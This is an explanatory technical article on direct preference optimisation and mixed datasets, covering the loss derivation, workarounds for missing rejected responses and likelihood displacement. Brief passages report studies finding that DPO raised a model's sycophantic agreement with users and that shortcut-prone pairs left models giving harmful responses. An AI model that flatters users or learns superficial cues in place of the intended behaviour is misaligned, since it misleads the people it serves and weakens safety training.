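# Preference training on data with and without negative examples: how direct preference optimisation and its relatives handle mixed datasets

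## Preference pairs, positive-only examples and how direct preference optimisation works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains language models on comparisons. Each training record holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is now a routine stage in training chat models. However, many prompts in developers' datasets have a single good response and nothing to compare it with, and the DPO loss cannot use these examples as they stand.

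A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

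π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it π_θ, where θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, which is usually tiny, so the losses use natural logarithms to turn the product into a sum. A response of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.37, has a log-probability of about −40.

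### Learning from good answers alone

After pre-training on large quantities of text, developers usually turn to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They gather prompts with good responses and adjust θ to make those responses more probable. For one example the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L_SFT = −log π_θ(y|x)

This is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which would reach zero if the model gave the good response a probability of one. SFT trains the model by imitation, so it needs only examples to imitate. *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview for engineers, makes the same distinction between SFT, which needs examples of a good response, and DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers.

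SFT gives a model no information about what to avoid. If the training example is a doctor's answer to a question about the dose of a common painkiller, SFT raises the probability of that answer. Since the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, the total probability of the others must fall, but the loss does not determine which of them become less likely. It does not distinguish a harmless paraphrase of the doctor's answer from a fluent answer with the dose wrong by a factor of ten, because neither appears in the formula. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate a related worry with a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers.

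### Pairs, positive-only examples and negative-only examples

Suppose a safety team is preparing a medical chatbot. For requests the chatbot should refuse, the team samples two responses from an earlier version of the model and asks a reviewer to pick the better one. Each of these records is a *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred (or chosen) response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for winning and losing). For ordinary medical questions, the team pays doctors to write one careful answer to each. These records are *positive-only examples* because they have no rejected response. The chat logs may also contain responses that users reported as harmful and nobody corrected. These are *negative-only examples*. Combining all these records gives a *mixed dataset*.

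The completions in a preference pair can be as short as one word. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, gives the prompt "The sky is" with "blue" as the chosen completion and "green" as the rejected one. The software is designed for datasets in which every record has both completions.

The usual recipe produces mixed data because it gathers demonstrations and comparisons separately. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, define two datasets, one of prompts with a single answer and one of prompts with a preferred and a dispreferred response. The RLHF recipe that Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* starts with demonstrations for SFT and collects comparisons afterwards. A team that follows this recipe has both kinds of data, usually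 for different prompts.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes a real case similar to the invented one. Its developers had a Japanese safety dataset, AnswerCarefully, with one answer to each prompt. They replaced the existing answers in most of their other sources with synthetic ones, but for this dataset they prioritised keeping the originals and had another model write only the reasoning that leads up to each answer. They used these records in SFT, repeating them 16 times because there were so few. For the preference stage, they took a separate set of safety prompts, sampled four responses to each from their own fine-tuned model, and paired the response that a judge model scored highest for safety with the one it scored lowest. This produced about 1,200 safety pairs for the smaller of the two models. None of these pairs contains an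 original AnswerCarefully answer, because the fine-tuned model generated both responses in each pair.

Splitting the data by stage like this is the simplest way to handle a mixed dataset. To see whether a single training stage could use all of it, we need to derive the pairwise loss and examine its terms.

### From comparisons to a loss

DPO starts from a model of how people choose. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the chance of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference between their scores:

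P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can only determine differences in reward, not its absolute level. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a well-known under-specification of this family of models.

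In classical RLHF, developers first fit a separate neural network, the reward model, to the comparisons. They then train the policy to earn high reward without straying far from where it began. The fixed starting point is the *reference model* π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where E stands for the average over responses drawn from the policy. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given prompt it is the average, again over the policy's own responses, of the log-ratio log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It equals zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The constant β sets the price of moving away. The penalty has a practical purpose: a reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was fitted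 to, and a policy free to wander would soon produce text on which the scores mean little. It could also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to find. With the KL term written out, the quantity to maximise for one prompt is the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns this into the task of minimising

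E[ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into a single logarithm with π(y|x) on top and π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) underneath. The lower part is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not sum to one. Their sum is the *partition function*

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) repairs the distribution and leaves a correction of −log Z(x) outside. What remains inside is the KL divergence between the policy and the repaired distribution. The correction does not depend on the policy at all, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

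π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy scales each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the scaling factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, Z(x) is 2.79, and the best policy's probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

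For a real language model nobody can carry out this calculation, because Z(x) sums over every response the model could possibly write. The step that Rafailov and colleagues contributed was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward of a response is thus β times its log-ratio, plus β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. In the example with three responses, β times the log-ratio is −0.103 for A and +0.097 for C. The difference between these values is 0.2, the same as the difference between the true rewards, although neither value is itself the true reward.

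After the cancellation only computable quantities are left. The term β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] has the name *implicit reward*, and the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one is the *margin*, m. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the recorded choice:

L_DPO = −log σ(m), with m = β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

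Direct preference optimisation uses no separate reward model and does not sample from the policy during training. However, its loss needs two responses to the same prompt, because the β log Z(x) term in each response's reward cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. A positive-only example has no second response, so the term remains.

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an objective, but not that they reach the same solution. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a tutorial on the mathematics, reports a toy example in which every RLHF solution also solves the DPO problem, but DPO has additional solutions that RLHF would not produce. This happens because DPO fits only the pairs in its dataset, so a response that appears in no pair has no term of its own in the loss. The tutorial concludes that DPO is unsuitable when the preference data covers the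 possible answers poorly, and argues that reinforcement learning suffers less from this problem because it draws fresh responses from the model during training.

### One pair before and after training

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which small changes to θ alter it fastest. For a single pair it is

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−m) [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor σ(−m) scales this push. It is close to 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the preferred one, and it shrinks towards 0 as the preferred response's reward becomes much higher. (An appendix to the original paper prints this factor with its sign reversed, but the main text has the correct form.) The SFT gradient, −∇ log π_θ(y|x),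 has no such factor and involves only one response.

Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weighting can make the model degenerate. One of their samples, meant to summarise a forum post, consists of the word "girl" followed by "when" repeated over and over.

In an example pair with β = 0.1, the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected response −42. After some training, the policy gives them −38 and −52.

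| Response | Reference log-probability | After training | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −40 | −38 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −42 | −52 | −10 | −1.0 |

At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero. Every pair in the dataset therefore starts with a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.693 and a gradient weight of 0.5. The reference model already assigned the preferred response about seven times the probability of the other, but this doesn't affect the starting values because the DPO loss depends only on changes from the reference.

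After training, the margin is 0.2 − (−1.0) = 1.2. The loss falls to −log σ(1.2) = 0.263, and the weight on this pair's gradient falls to σ(−1.2) = 0.23, less than half its original value. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the policy's implicit rewards imply a 77 per cent chance that a judge would choose the preferred response.

Most of that margin came from the rejected response, which became some 22,000 times less probable and contributed 1.0. The preferred response became about seven times as probable and contributed 0.2. These proportions are invented, but according to Hugging Face, DPO usually widens the margin more by suppressing rejected completions than by promoting preferred ones, and the loss can keep falling even while the preferred response loses probability.

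With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same log-probabilities would give a margin of 6 and a gradient weight of about 0.002, so the pair would have almost no further effect on training. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the reference model is enough to make the loss small. This preserves the effect of the KL penalty, even though the formula no longer has an explicit KL term.

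### What the rejected response adds

The original DPO experiments directly tested whether the rejected responses in preference pairs improve training. Rafailov and colleagues started from a GPT-J model already fine-tuned with SFT on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one copy with DPO on human preference pairs, one with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and one with SFT on the preferred summaries alone. GPT-4 judged the outputs against human-written summaries. DPO won about 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO 57 per cent at its best setting. The copy trained only on preferred summaries did not improve significantly on the starting model.

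That comparison keeps the good answers the same and removes the bad ones, so it isolates the effect of the bad answers about as well as such a test can. However, it is old, it used models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it relied on GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers checked GPT-4's judgements against people's and found that it agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

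In a second experiment, on dialogue, there was no fine-tuned model to use as the reference, so the team trained one with SFT on the preferred responses and then ran DPO on the full pairs. Each preferred response was therefore used first as a positive-only example and later as half of a comparison. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses improved on the preferred ones in the dataset.

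*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, provides more recent evidence. Responses that were no longer useful to imitate through SFT gave a useful training signal again when they were paired with worse ones. The report attributes this to *delta learning*, the idea that the gap in quality between the two responses matters much more than the absolute quality of either.

Preference pairs can, however, teach a model behaviour that their makers did not intend. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the same Olmo 3 data, which contains 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 pairs from multi-turn conversations. In the delta-learning pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected ones.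 The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the DPO stage, and the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more of this behaviour than training on the judged pairs alone.

### DPO in recent model reports

Developers of open models still use DPO, although it is more than three years old and reinforcement learning has taken over much of the work on reasoning. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, describes the typical modern recipe as SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with DPO usually coming after SFT. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic models, lists DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, as its preference stage. Smaller research projects divide their data in the same way. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors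 Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), the researchers used single reference answers for SFT, then sampled five new answers per prompt and kept the best and worst as a DPO pair if their scores were far enough apart.

The LLM-jp-4 developers used no reinforcement learning. They ran DPO as the final stage, on 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the larger one, with β = 0.5 and log-probabilities summed over the whole response. For general helpfulness, they kept a pair only if the better response scored above 6 out of 10 and at least 2 points higher than the other, and they dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The evaluation in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* compares finished models, so it does not isolate the effect of the DPO stage.

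DPO does not always work at the first attempt. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the chip-maker AMD in which each token passes through only a few of 64 specialised sub-networks, called experts. A naive DPO run converged but left the model less accurate on benchmarks than it had been after SFT. The team traced the drop to mechanisms that spread tokens evenly over the experts. The settings of these mechanisms suited the much higher learning rates of earlier training stages. During DPO, the top-ranked expert changed for 54 per cent of tokens with the mechanisms on and 5 per cent with them off. With them off, DPO improved the quality of responses while preserving the model's reasoning.

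The same report describes a current training set with about 2.9 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs for DPO, or roughly nineteen single good responses for every comparison.

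## What happens to the pairwise loss when the rejected response is missing

The DPO loss is undefined for a positive-only example because there is no second reward to subtract, so β log Z(x) does not cancel. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that training on single responses requires learning this term explicitly.

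### What the missing term does

The term β log Z(x) reflects how good the reference model already is at a prompt. Suppose good responses have a reward of 1, bad ones 0, and β = 0.1. On an easy question the reference model gives a good response 90 per cent of the time, and on a hard one 1 per cent of the time. Then β log Z(x) is 0.989 for the easy question and 0.540 for the hard one. The best policy makes each good response 1.11 times as probable on the easy question and about 100 times as probable on the hard one. A positive-only dataset labels both answers "good", so the labels don't indicate which of these changes the model should make.

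*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls computing Z(x) impractical. The sum requires a reward for every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^188 responses of exactly 40 tokens.

A second response to the same prompt removes the need to know Z(x). Under the best policy, r(x, y) minus β times the log-ratio equals β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt. Richemond and colleagues therefore define a loss as half the variance of that quantity across responses. Estimating the variance from two responses gives a loss closely related to that of IPO, a relative of DPO that uses squared errors. A single response gives no estimate of the variance, and any policy is consistent with it for some value of Z(x).

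Estimating Z(x) from the dataset also fails when each prompt has one response. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (Faye, Azzag and Lebbah, 2025) sums over the scored responses for each prompt, and its training data has several per prompt. With only one, the estimate becomes π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β). Substituting this into the paper's loss leaves ½(log π_θ(y|x))², which contains neither the reward nor the reference model. Minimising it would make a harmful response more probable in the same way as a good one.

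Any method that gives a positive-only example a DPO-style reward must replace the missing rejected-response term. The replacement can be a second response or a number, and some methods learn or estimate the number. SFT avoids the problem because its loss contains no reward.

### Four simple workarounds

A developer can try four simple workarounds before designing a new method. In the table, y_w is the known good response, y_p is a placeholder in the rejected slot, ρ is the log-ratio of y_w, and m is the margin. The formulas omit the prompt. All four gradients follow from the DPO gradient by algebra.

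| Workaround | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the record | None | None |
| Copy y_w into the rejected slot | 0.693 | 0 |
| Use a placeholder y_p | −log σ(m) | −β σ(−m) [∇ log π_θ(y_w) − ∇ log π_θ(y_p)] |
| Set the rejected reward to zero | −log σ(βρ) | −β σ(−βρ) ∇ log π_θ(y_w) |

Dropping a record that has no rejected response loses its content. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) write in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* that DPO and similar methods discard abundant unpaired responses, including those that developers collected for SFT. In a dataset with the proportions of AMD's Instella-MoE, this would remove nineteen records out of twenty. The model may already have learned much of their content during SFT, so removing them probably matters less than the count suggests. Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that unpaired responses are still useful at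 the preference stage. Their method, which trains on pairs and unpaired responses together, did better with 1 per cent of a preference dataset than strong baselines did with 10 per cent. However, both its loss function and its data differed from the baselines', so the comparison does not isolate the value of the unpaired responses.

Copying the good response into the rejected slot satisfies software that requires two completions, but the model learns nothing from the pair. The two implicit rewards are always identical, so the margin m stays at zero and the loss stays at −log 0.5 = 0.693. The gradient is zero because the weight σ(−m) = 0.5 multiplies the difference between two identical gradients. The copies still dilute the gradient from real pairs if the software averages the loss over a batch. If nineteen records in twenty are copies, the real pairs contribute a twentieth of the gradient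 they would have contributed alone, and the reported loss cannot fall below 0.658, however well the model learns the real pairs.

### Placeholder responses

Substituting a placeholder for the missing rejected response produces a gradient. At the start, with β = 0.1, training pushes the good response's probability up with a weight of 0.05 and the placeholder's down with the same weight. But the model can enlarge the margin by lowering only the placeholder's probability.

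Suppose the rejected response to a medical question is an empty string, so the model stops immediately. The reference model gives this a log-probability of −10. Training could lower it to −60 while leaving the doctor's answer exactly as probable as before. The margin would then be 5 and the loss 0.007, and the weight on the doctor's answer would have fallen from 0.05 to 0.0007. The chatbot's answers would hardly change, because the empty response already had a probability of only about 0.00005. The model could lower the loss on every such record by learning not to stop at the first token, whatever the medical content.

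Using gibberish as the rejected response allows a similar shortcut. The placeholder never appears as a preferred response elsewhere in the data, and that separation is risky. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) explains that when no response is preferred in one pair and rejected in another, DPO can reduce the probability of every rejected response to zero while leaving the preferred ones with any probability above zero, however small. According to *InfoPO* (2025), lowering the probability of text that is already unlikely can also lower the probability of the preferred response when the two share tokens.

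The choice of rejected responses also affects which policy training aims for. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) proves that, if the preferred responses come from the reference model, a given target policy π* requires rejected responses from a distribution proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · [π_ref(y|x)/π*(y|x)]^β

For the earlier example with responses A, B and C, whose reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this gives 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. Suitable rejected responses, unlike gibberish, therefore look much like the reference model's ordinary output, with slightly more of the answers that the target policy gives less often. The theorem does not strictly apply to the doctors' answers, which do not come from the reference model, but it shows that a placeholder is not a neutral substitute for a missing rejected response.

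The argument about empty strings and gibberish is based on the loss formula, and the closest measurements use more realistic rejected responses. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, trained three small models to write out answers to medical exam questions instead of picking a letter. The correct option was the preferred response and a randomly chosen incorrect option was the rejected one. On two of the models, the DPO loss fell sharply near step 400, to 0.066 and 0.030, before rising to a plateau. A pair with a loss of 0.066 has a gradient weight of about 0.06, and a pair with a loss of 0.030 has a weight of about 0.03, compared with 0.5 at the start.

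| Model | Exact match, SFT | Exact match, DPO | Word overlap, SFT | Word overlap, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.775 | 0.630 | 0.134 | 0.099 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.570 | 0.640 | 0.124 | 0.113 |

Tanna and Jindal suggest that random wrong answers help models with weak prior knowledge and carry little information for stronger ones. The exact-match scores fit this explanation, but DPO scored below SFT on all three models on their main measure, word overlap (token F1). They ran DPO only once per model and tested on 500 questions, so the Llama result in particular needs repeating. Their wrong options were at least plausible medical terms. Gibberish should be easier to separate from the right answer, but they did not test it.

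Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, give stronger evidence that an easy contrast can produce a low loss without the intended learning. They trained six models on 10,000 safety prompts. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate preferred from rejected responses with almost no overlap. The loss fell gradually when the model wrote all the responses and a reward model picked the best and worst.

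The researchers then tested the models with harmful requests. After training on the GPT-4o pairs, the models gave fully harmful responses to between 30 and 66 per cent of them, depending on the model. After training on their own responses, the range was 1 to 29 per cent, and every model gave fewer fully harmful responses than it did after training on the GPT-4o pairs. The researchers conclude that the models had learned superficial differences between the two sources, but they could not identify which differences mattered. In a related dataset, matching the responses for length or relevance or removing formatting artefacts did not solve the problem. The safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate, rather than from pairs of very similar responses.

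### Borrowing an answer from another prompt

An answer to another question can stand in for the missing rejected response, and because it is fluent, the model cannot reject it as gibberish. If a doctor's answer about painkillers is paired with an answer about sprained ankles, and both are scored as responses to the painkiller question, the partition function still cancels. However, the model can tell the two apart by subject alone, so it can learn to stay on topic without learning anything about the correct dose.

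In *Relative Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) test a different way of comparing responses across prompts. They score each response under its own prompt, which leaves β[log Z(x_i) − log Z(x_j)] in the reward difference. They treat Z as constant and give more weight to comparisons between similar prompts, where this assumption is more plausible.

When a Mistral model was trained on dialogue data with ordinary DPO, GPT-4 preferred its outputs to the dataset's own preferred responses 72.3 per cent of the time. Comparing every good response in a batch with every bad one, with equal weights, reduced this to 68.4 per cent. Weighting the comparisons by prompt similarity raised it to 75.0 per cent, even with the original pairs split up. The advantage did not hold for every model. On the smaller of two LLaMA models, the similarity-weighted method with split pairs scored 61.3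 per cent, against 63.7 for DPO. These experiments also had real rejected responses. They show that a bad answer to a similar question can be useful, but a developer who has only good answers cannot use this method.

### Setting the rejected reward to zero

The remaining workaround replaces the missing implicit reward with zero. The loss becomes −log σ(βρ), and only the good response contributes to the gradient. At the start of training ρ is zero, so the weight on ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) is β × 0.5, or 0.05 with β = 0.1. In SFT with the log-probabilities summed over the response, the weight is 1 throughout. For a response that starts with a log-probability of −40, the weight falls as follows:

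| Log-probability | Log-ratio ρ | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| −30 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| −20 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| Near 0 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

The zero-reward loss is a self-limiting form of SFT. For a single example, both losses reach their minimum when the response has a probability of one, but the zero-reward loss gives the example less weight as the response becomes more probable. If the response becomes less probable than under the reference model, the weight rises above 0.05, up to β.

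The difference in scale affects the balance between DPO pairs and positive-only examples in a mixed batch. Under the zero-reward loss, the good responses in both start with a weight of 0.05. A summed SFT loss would give the positive-only response twenty times that weight. Software that averages the SFT loss over tokens would give a 40-token response a weight of 0.025, half its starting weight under the zero-reward loss.

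Setting the missing response's implicit reward to zero assumes that its true reward is β log Z(x), so the loss compares the good response with an imaginary one at exactly that level. The loss also has no way to stop at the right increase in probability for each prompt. In the earlier example, the best policy makes a good response to the easy question only 1.11 times as probable. At that point the weight is still 0.0497, almost its starting value, so training continues to raise the response's probability.

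Lee and colleagues also imagine a second response to compare with each unpaired one, but they replace its reward with a threshold that they estimate from the real pairs. Their reward is the average log-probability per token multiplied by β, which is always negative. Every response would therefore count as bad if the threshold were zero, so zero is a sensible starting point only for a reward that measures change from a reference model.

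Richemond and colleagues show that, in their squared-error loss, removing the term for Z(x) or replacing it with an arbitrary function biases the gradient when the responses do not come from the current policy, as is the case with the doctors' answers. Their proof does not directly apply to the zero-reward loss, which has a different shape, but it is still a reason to distrust an arbitrary constant.

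Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) derive their objective differently in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, and find that with only positive examples it reduces to maximum likelihood, the SFT objective. The zero-reward loss changes how strongly the model imitates the positive examples over time, but it still contains no information about what to avoid.

### When pairs and single answers come from different sources

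Theppreference pairs and positive-only examples in a mixed dataset can also cover different kinds of request, and no choice of loss removes this problem. In the medical chatbot example, all the pairs concern requests that the chatbot should refuse, while all the positive-only examples are answers to ordinary medical questions. The model therefore learns when to refuse from contrast, but learns to answer medical questions only by imitation. The medical examples do not directly lower the probability of a fluent answer with the wrong dose, and the pairs do not show the model that it should answer ordinary medical questions instead of refusing them.

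This also makes the results hard to interpret. If the chatbot handles dangerous requests well but makes mistakes about doses, the cause could be the lack of rejected medical answers. It could equally be that dosing is harder, or that the doctors' writing style was hard to imitate. Topic, author and type of training signal all change together, so an overall score cannot separate their effects.

Filling the rejected slots can turn this confound into a shortcut. If doctors wrote every preferred medical answer and a model wrote every rejected one, authorship predicts the label perfectly. Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect within preference pairs, but they did not train on a mix of pairs and positive-only examples, so their result applies to such datasets only by analogy.

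A team can isolate the effect of contrast by taking pairs from one source and deleting the rejected response from a random half, so that both halves cover the same topics and come from the same authors. Yin and colleagues did something close to this when they split pairs from a single dataset and shuffled the responses. This makes their comparison cleaner, but it does not show how the method would perform when the good answers come from doctors and the comparisons come from another source.

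## Why preferred responses can become less likely during pairwise training

DPO can reduce its loss on a preference pair while making both responses less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls during training even as the loss falls. Other responses must gain the lost probability, and the loss does not determine which ones.

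### The same loss at different likelihoods

The pair in the earlier worked example started with log-probabilities of −40 for the preferred response and −42 for the rejected one, with β = 0.1. Suppose training moves them to −45 and −67. The implicit rewards become −0.5 and −2.5, so the margin is 2.0 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127. This is lower than the final loss of 0.263 in the earlier example, even though the preferred response is now about 148 times less probable than at the start.

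The loss doesn't register this because adding the same constant c to both log-probabilities leaves the margin unchanged:

β[log π_θ(y_w|x) + c − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − β[log π_θ(y_l|x) + c − log π_ref(y_l|x)] = m

The two βc terms cancel, just as β log Z(x) did in the derivation of DPO, so all the outcomes below have the same loss.

| Preferred | Rejected | Margin | Loss | Preferred response compared with the start |
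|---|---|---|---|---|
| −35 | −57 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 148 times more probable |
| −40 | −62 | 2.0 | 0.127 | Unchanged |
| −45 | −67 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 148 times less probable |
| −60 | −82 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 485 million times less probable |

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this property *likelihood underdetermination* and traces it to a regulariser that DPO applies only in truncated form. The gradient weight is also the same in every row, at 0.012 (β times σ(−2)) compared with 0.05 at the start, so further DPO updates do little to raise the preferred response's likelihood again.

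The DPO loss is shift-invariant, so it allows the probability of the preferred response to fall, but this does not explain why the fall happens. The DPO gradient directly pushes that probability up, so when it falls, some other effect must outweigh the push.

### The risk to positive-only examples

A fall in absolute likelihood matters more on a mixed dataset. In the medical chatbot example, if the log-probability of a doctor's answer falls from −40 to −45, the supervised loss on that answer rises by 5. The DPO loss on the refusal pairs has no term for that answer, but both losses train the same parameters θ, so an update that widens the margin on a refusal pair can also lower the probability of the doctor's answer.

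Two studies provide some evidence for this kind of interference. Razin and colleagues prove that adding other preference pairs to the training set can make a preferred response less likely, even when those pairs express different preferences from the original pair. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied how an update on one example changes predictions on others. They found that SFT on one question's answer also made that answer more probable as a response to unrelated questions. Neither team mixed pairs with positive-only examples, so the size of the effect on a mixed dataset is unknown.

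If the team runs SFT on the doctors' answers and then DPO on the pairs, no term in the DPO loss opposes a fall in the answers' likelihood. More SFT beforehand may not help, because Ren and Sutherland found that the fall in preferred responses' likelihood during DPO was worse after longer SFT. Adding a supervised term to the DPO loss would at least oppose the fall.

### Similarity between the two responses

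Razin and colleagues attribute displacement to similarity between the model's internal representations of the paired responses. They first reduced the problem to one prompt and one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with. After giving three models one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens and averaged the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training.

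| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes" because of how language models score tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding*. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, the *unembedding*, and the token's score is the inner product of the two lists (the sum of the products of matching entries). The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. To widen the gap between two tokens, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding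 minus the rejected token's. If the two unembeddings are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may favour a third token, such as "Yes".

In an invented example with two-number unembeddings, the preferred response "No" is (1, 0), the rejected response "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−0.5, −1). Their starting probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1). Moving the hidden embedding two units in that direction changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. The new probabilities are 0.43, 0.03 and 0.54. The loss falls because "No" is now much more likely relative to "Never", but the probability of "No" has also fallen, and "Yes" is now the most likely response.

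For longer responses, the researchers derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings along the preferred and rejected responses, then

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where the first term is an inner product and the second is the squared length of H_w. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely, which is not true of a real network, so the score needed an empirical test. The researchers ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset, UltraFeedback, by CHES score and trained models separately on subsets of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking. The higher the subset's score, the more its preferred responses lost probability, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring subsets they gained. Two other measures of similarity, including the number of edits needed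 to turn one response into the other, did not predict the falls. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the preferred one, so part of the ranking may reflect length.

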